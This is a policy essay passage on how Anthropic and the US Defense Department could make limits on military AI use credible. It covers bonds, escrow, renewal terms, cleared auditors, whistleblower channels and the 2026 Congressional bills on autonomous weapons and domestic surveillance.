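The best hostage is worth a lot to the party that gives it and little to the party that holds it. In *Credible Commitments*, a paper on how companies make their promises to each other believable, the economist Oliver Williamson (1983) gives the old-fashioned example of a king who has to send one of his two daughters abroad as a hostage. If he loves them equally, he should send the plainer one, because the other ruler will be less tempted to keep her.

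To see how large a bond would have to be, let each unit in the earlier example stand for $10 million, so that a year of cheating gains the state $30 million. Suppose the developer detects a breach one time in five. If the state loses nothing except the bond, the bond must be at least $150 million, because a one-in-five chance of losing $150 million costs $30 million on average. If the developer also leaves, and a rival's model is nearly as good (p = 9), the break itself costs the state $40 million and the bond can shrink to $110 million. In general, the forfeited sum F must satisfy

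F ≥ (b − c)/q − δ(c − p)/(1 − δ).

False accusations make bonds much less attractive. Suppose the developer stays whatever happens, but each year an honest state has a 5% chance of losing the bond by mistake. Cheating then raises the risk of losing it by only 15 percentage points, so the bond has to be $200 million, equal to the ceiling of Anthropic's whole contract. An honest state would lose $10 million a year on average, which cancels out what it gains by using this developer instead of the rival and leaves it no better off than if it switched.

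Another problem with a monetary penalty is that Anthropic would profit from finding breaches if it received the forfeited sum. The money could go to the Treasury instead. The government as a whole would then lose nothing, but the Department would, and its officials decide whether to keep the promise. Congress could still cancel the penalty by topping up the Department's budget. There are also legal obstacles, because courts dislike penalties and federal officials may not commit money that Congress has not provided.

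An official's career may be a better hostage than the Department's money. According to Rep. Sara Jacobs' office (*Rep. Sara Jacobs Votes Against NDAA Due to Lack of Constraints*, 2026), the House version of the annual defence bill would require policies that identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force by an AI-enabled system. A named commander would have a career to lose, and no developer could want to take it. But the commander's superiors would decide whether to punish a breach, and they may have approved of it.

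The developer can offer a hostage in return. If its model runs in its own cloud, it could deposit a copy with a neutral company, which would give the copy to the Department if the developer cut off supply. Buyers of business software have long used this kind of escrow. Escrow would address the Department's fear of losing a system mid-operation, but it would also raise p, because the state could cheat and still have the model. The escrow company should therefore release the copy only if the developer cut off supply without an independent finding that the state had broken its promise.

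### Small steps and renewal dates

Two people who each want the other to give a million dollars to charity may both hesitate to go first. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling suggested dividing the gift into many small payments, so that each person can test the other's good faith while risking little. A developer could similarly license its model to the state for three months at a time and renew only if it is satisfied with the state's conduct, so it could refuse without having to prove a breach.

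With a rival ready at p = 9, the developer had to detect 75% of breaches when decisions were yearly. When decisions are quarterly, the state gains only a quarter as much before the developer can react, while the loss from a break stays about the same. The developer then needs to detect about 17% of breaches each quarter, which amounts to a 53% chance of detection over a year of continuous cheating.

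This works only if the gain from cheating also arrives in small pieces. If the Department could build profiles of a million Americans in one quarter and go on using them, it would get most of the benefit before the first renewal. A known final date also weakens the arrangement, as it did in Selten's ten contracts, so the parties do better to leave the end date open.

The Department would be very unlikely to accept a model that stopped working on a fixed date during a war. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement. The developer could instead let the state keep the version it has and make each new version conditional on renewal. Developers replace their models often enough for this to matter, but a state can ignore the threat of losing new versions if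 it is content with the old one or can switch to a good rival.

### Equal terms for every developer

An equal-terms clause, known in trade agreements as most-favoured-nation treatment, entitles each developer to the best terms the state gives any of them. Each developer signs its own clause with the state, so the developers need not promise each other anything. OpenAI asked the Department for equal terms in February, but the request was not binding because its rivals' contracts had no such clause.

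The clause would reduce what the state gains by changing supplier. If Anthropic's contract alone ruled out mass surveillance, the Department could do that work with Grok. If every contract ruled it out, switching would not help, and p might fall from 9 to 8 in the example. The required detection rate would then fall from 75% to 37.5%. But the temptation to cheat would grow, because the state could no longer do the forbidden work openly with another developer's model. If b rose from 13 to 15, the required rate would rise to 62.5%.

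The state would also bargain harder. A limit that barely restricts it in one contract may restrict it a great deal in eight, so it may prefer to refuse everyone. The "any lawful use" order of January set equal terms by removing every developer's limits. A state that wants to reward a compliant developer can also do so without changing the clause, by sending it more work or granting its staff security clearances faster. A developer would need somebody else to compare the contracts to notice even a plain difference in wording, since it may not be allowed to read them.

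### Auditors who can see secrets

Several people outside the chain of command can already examine the Department's secret work. Its inspector general can demand records, although the Secretary may block an inquiry on national-security grounds if he tells Congress why. Congressional committees receive classified briefings and control the budget, but they often cannot pass on what they learn. Senator Ron Wyden knew from secret briefings that James Clapper's "Not wittingly" answer to him in 2013 was wrong, but could not say so in public.

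An auditor could get around this problem if both sides agreed beforehand to keep the public answer very short. Suppose the Department and a developer agree on a yes-or-no question, such as whether anyone used the model to combine the location records of more than 1,000 Americans without a warrant. The Department keeps a full log, and an agreed filter flags suspicious requests. Auditors with security clearances choose some of these at random and read the case files, which show the purpose that the prompts leave out. Once a year they publish one word, "kept" or "broken", and send any details to the committees in a classified annex.

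The report's date has to be fixed, because a report at an unusual time would reveal that something had happened. The parties should also agree that a missing report counts as a verdict of "broken". Otherwise the Department could delay an audit that was going badly. An enemy who read the verdict would learn nothing about targets or methods. American intelligence agencies already release something comparable, a yearly count of the FBI's searches for Americans in one foreign-intelligence database.

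Such an audit could take little work. In the earlier example, a filter raised 10,089 alarms in a year, of which 90 were real. Auditors who read 500 of those alarms at random would have a 99% chance of including at least one real breach, compared with 5% if they drew the 500 from all million requests. These figures assume that the auditors recognise a breach once they have the file, and that the log is complete. The audit would miss any forbidden searches that an agency ran on an unrecorded system.

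The Department would have to trust the auditor not to leak secrets or use the audit to second-guess its operations. The developer would have to trust the auditor more, since it would receive only a one-word finding that it could not check. The developer's employees and customers would also have to decide whether to believe that finding. Appointing the auditor jointly for a fixed term would help, but the government would still issue the auditor's clearance and could withdraw it.

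In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Department's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the notice that the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, seems the safest choice for this kind of audit because the President cannot dismiss its head, though intelligence agencies have often resisted its inquiries.

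### Protected channels for insiders

An engineer or analyst who sees a breach needs someone they can lawfully tell. Senator Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act would create confidential and anonymous channels for reporting misuse of AI, according to MeriTalk. A channel like this could help a developer's cleared staff if it covered contractors. They may be unable to tell their own managers what they saw, but they could tell an inspector general or an auditor, who would consider it in the yearly verdict.

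If 50 people know about a forbidden programme and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If only five know, the chance is less than 10%. The 2% figure may be far too high, since many insiders knew about the bulk collection of phone records for years before Edward Snowden disclosed it.

A 2019 case shows how a reporting channel can work under pressure. An intelligence officer complained to an inspector general about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the acting director of national intelligence withheld the complaint from Congress. The inspector general told the congressional committees that the complaint existed without revealing its contents, and they received it within weeks. The President dismissed the inspector general the following April, so the next one in that position will know that telling Congress can work and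 that dismissal may follow.

### What Congress had done by December 2026

A statute would bind the Department whichever model it used. That includes models with no contractual limits, such as the dozens of open-weight models the Department had already deployed by March, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon*. A statute would also make the "any lawful use" clause work in the developers' favor. If Congress banned a use, the clause would stop covering it in every contract at once, without any developer having to negotiate.

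By early December 2026 Congress had not enacted either of Anthropic's red lines. Several bills contained versions of them.

| Measure | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance in the United States | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin, March) | No lethal force without appropriate human judgment and supervision; the Secretary may waive this | No tracking without an individual legal basis | Introduced |
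| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand, June) | Restricts fully autonomous weapons | Restricts it | Introduced |
| HALO Act (Schiff, June) | A human commander keeps final authority | No profiling based solely on constitutionally protected activity | Introduced |
| Senate defence bill (June) | Human judgment, a means to stop the system, targeting records | Bans AI tracking, apparently with wide exceptions | Passed in committee only |
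| House defence bill (July) | Policies must identify the responsible commanders | No ban reported | Passed by the House |
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act (July) | No intentional killing without meaningful human oversight | No ban reported | Introduced |

The defence bill has the best chance, because Congress passes one every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June. Senator Elissa Slotkin told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, that a provision's place in the base text meant the two parties agreed on it. The full Senate never voted on the bill. Democrats blocked debate on 14 July because of the Iran war and total spending, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports, and the House passed its own version eight days later. Rocco, who writes for the advocacy group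 Americans for Responsible Innovation, complains in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the House draft did not strengthen the rules on human control.

Staff began merging the two versions in September. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) listed the main disagreements, and military AI was not among them. The negotiators may have agreed on it or given it little priority. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that leaders had added restrictions on chip exports to China and might release the final text within days. Until they do, outsiders cannot tell whether the rules on military AI have survived.

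If the rules are dropped, Democrats can try again in January, when they take control of both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Fifty-six senators are too few to end a filibuster or override a veto. Meanwhile, the Department has continued to set up a new Autonomous Warfare Command, and a memo of 3 December set milestones for establishing it by next October, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

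### What the bills would forbid

The Senate committee mostly followed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill would ban the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without a warrant, wherever the data came from, but it exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". A government lawyer could argue, much as with OpenAI's contract, that the ban does not cover buying location records because buying them is lawful. If the committee kept this exception, the provision may change little. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the committee's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic bills.

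Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* is stricter. It has no exception for what the law otherwise allows, and it requires an "individualized, articulable legal basis" for tracking anyone, which would be hard to find for a search through everybody's records. It also ties the Department to the autonomous-weapons directive "dated January 25, 2023", so officials could not loosen the rule by rewriting the directive. The Coons-Reed bill, by contrast, repeatedly allows a "successor directive" to replace the Department rules it cites.

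The bills' weapons provisions rely on the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Department's own policy already uses without clearly defining it. The Coons-Reed bill sets out two levels based on how dangerous a failure would be, but doesn't specify what a person has to do at either level. The committee's text is more substantive. The Arms Control Association reports that it would require operators to be able to supervise and stop a system, and would require the system to keep records of how it selected targets.

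Both bills allow exceptions for weapons. Slotkin's bill would let the Secretary personally waive the ban for a year at a time if he certified that the weapon made no more errors than trained people and notified Congress within five days. The Coons-Reed bill would exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if the Secretary found it safer than supervised alternatives and no defence committee objected within 30 days. Courts may strike down the committee veto, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overrule an executive decision without passing a law.

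### A law against secret conduct

A government can violate a ban without the public finding out. From 2001 the National Security Agency intercepted some Americans' international communications without the warrants that a 1978 statute required, and the public learned of it only when the New York Times reported it in 2005. People who suspect that the government is watching them also have trouble suing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or was about to.

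The defence bills would create more evidence, but mostly inside the Department. The Senate version would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would not include a surveillance programme that worked as intended. It would also have a testing office check weapons, but the Department's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds. Slotkin's bill contains no penalty for breaking its bans and gives nobody a right to sue over them.

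Rules that can be checked by timing or counting would be easier to enforce. Axios reported in April that Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, to give an operator at least a few seconds to think before approving a strike. An auditor could check compliance from the system's records. The rule would prevent the fastest rubber-stamping, though an operator could still wait five seconds without thinking.

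### Who should set the rules

*Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares Anthropic's limits to Lockheed Martin selling the military an F-35 and then choosing its missions. Voters can replace a government whose military policy they dislike, but not Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. A later president may also need to drop a supplier over its politics. Rozenshtein imagines a 2029 administration that wants to drop xAI because the company refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Anyone who wants that administration to be free to switch suppliers has to accept that the present Department may switch too.

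The comparison with the F-35 is not quite fair to Anthropic, because the Department accepted the limits when it signed the contract. The American government also often sets conditions when it sells weapons, such as requiring foreign buyers to promise to use them only for purposes like self-defence, but unlike Anthropic, it answers to voters.

Rozenshtein also defends the supplier's right to decline, as do Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who think the Pentagon can reasonably demand products that meet its needs and Anthropic can reasonably refuse to make them. They object only to the government's threats. A developer also has reason not to treat legality as enough, because much surveillance law predates machines that can watch millions of people at once. If it waited for Congress to update the law, it might help do lasting harm that later legislators would have forbidden.

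These positions conflict less than the public argument suggested. The government's objection is strongest when the government has no substitute for what a supplier withholds. That was nearly true of Claude for a few months, and it would be true of a coalition that included every developer. The objection is weak when the supplier is one of several and states its limits openly before the sale.

Tillipman, Rozenshtein, Schneier and Sanders all conclude that limits on the military should come from public law. Tillipman argues that a contract binds only its signatories and that a supplier usually gets a remedy long after the contested use. Rosen adds that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's agreement protected foreigners from mass surveillance, although allied governments have worried about it since the Snowden disclosures. Congress might not protect foreigners either, but it could at least debate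 the question in public.

They are right about the limits on the state, but legislation would not settle everything. Congress might approve a use that a developer considers wrong, and the developer would still need to be able to refuse. The Defense Production Act might let a president compel it to help, and the surviving designation shows that declining lawful work can have serious consequences. Representative Sam Liccardo proposed an amendment to the Act that would have stopped agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology. It failed in committee 25 to 16, along party lines, according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*.
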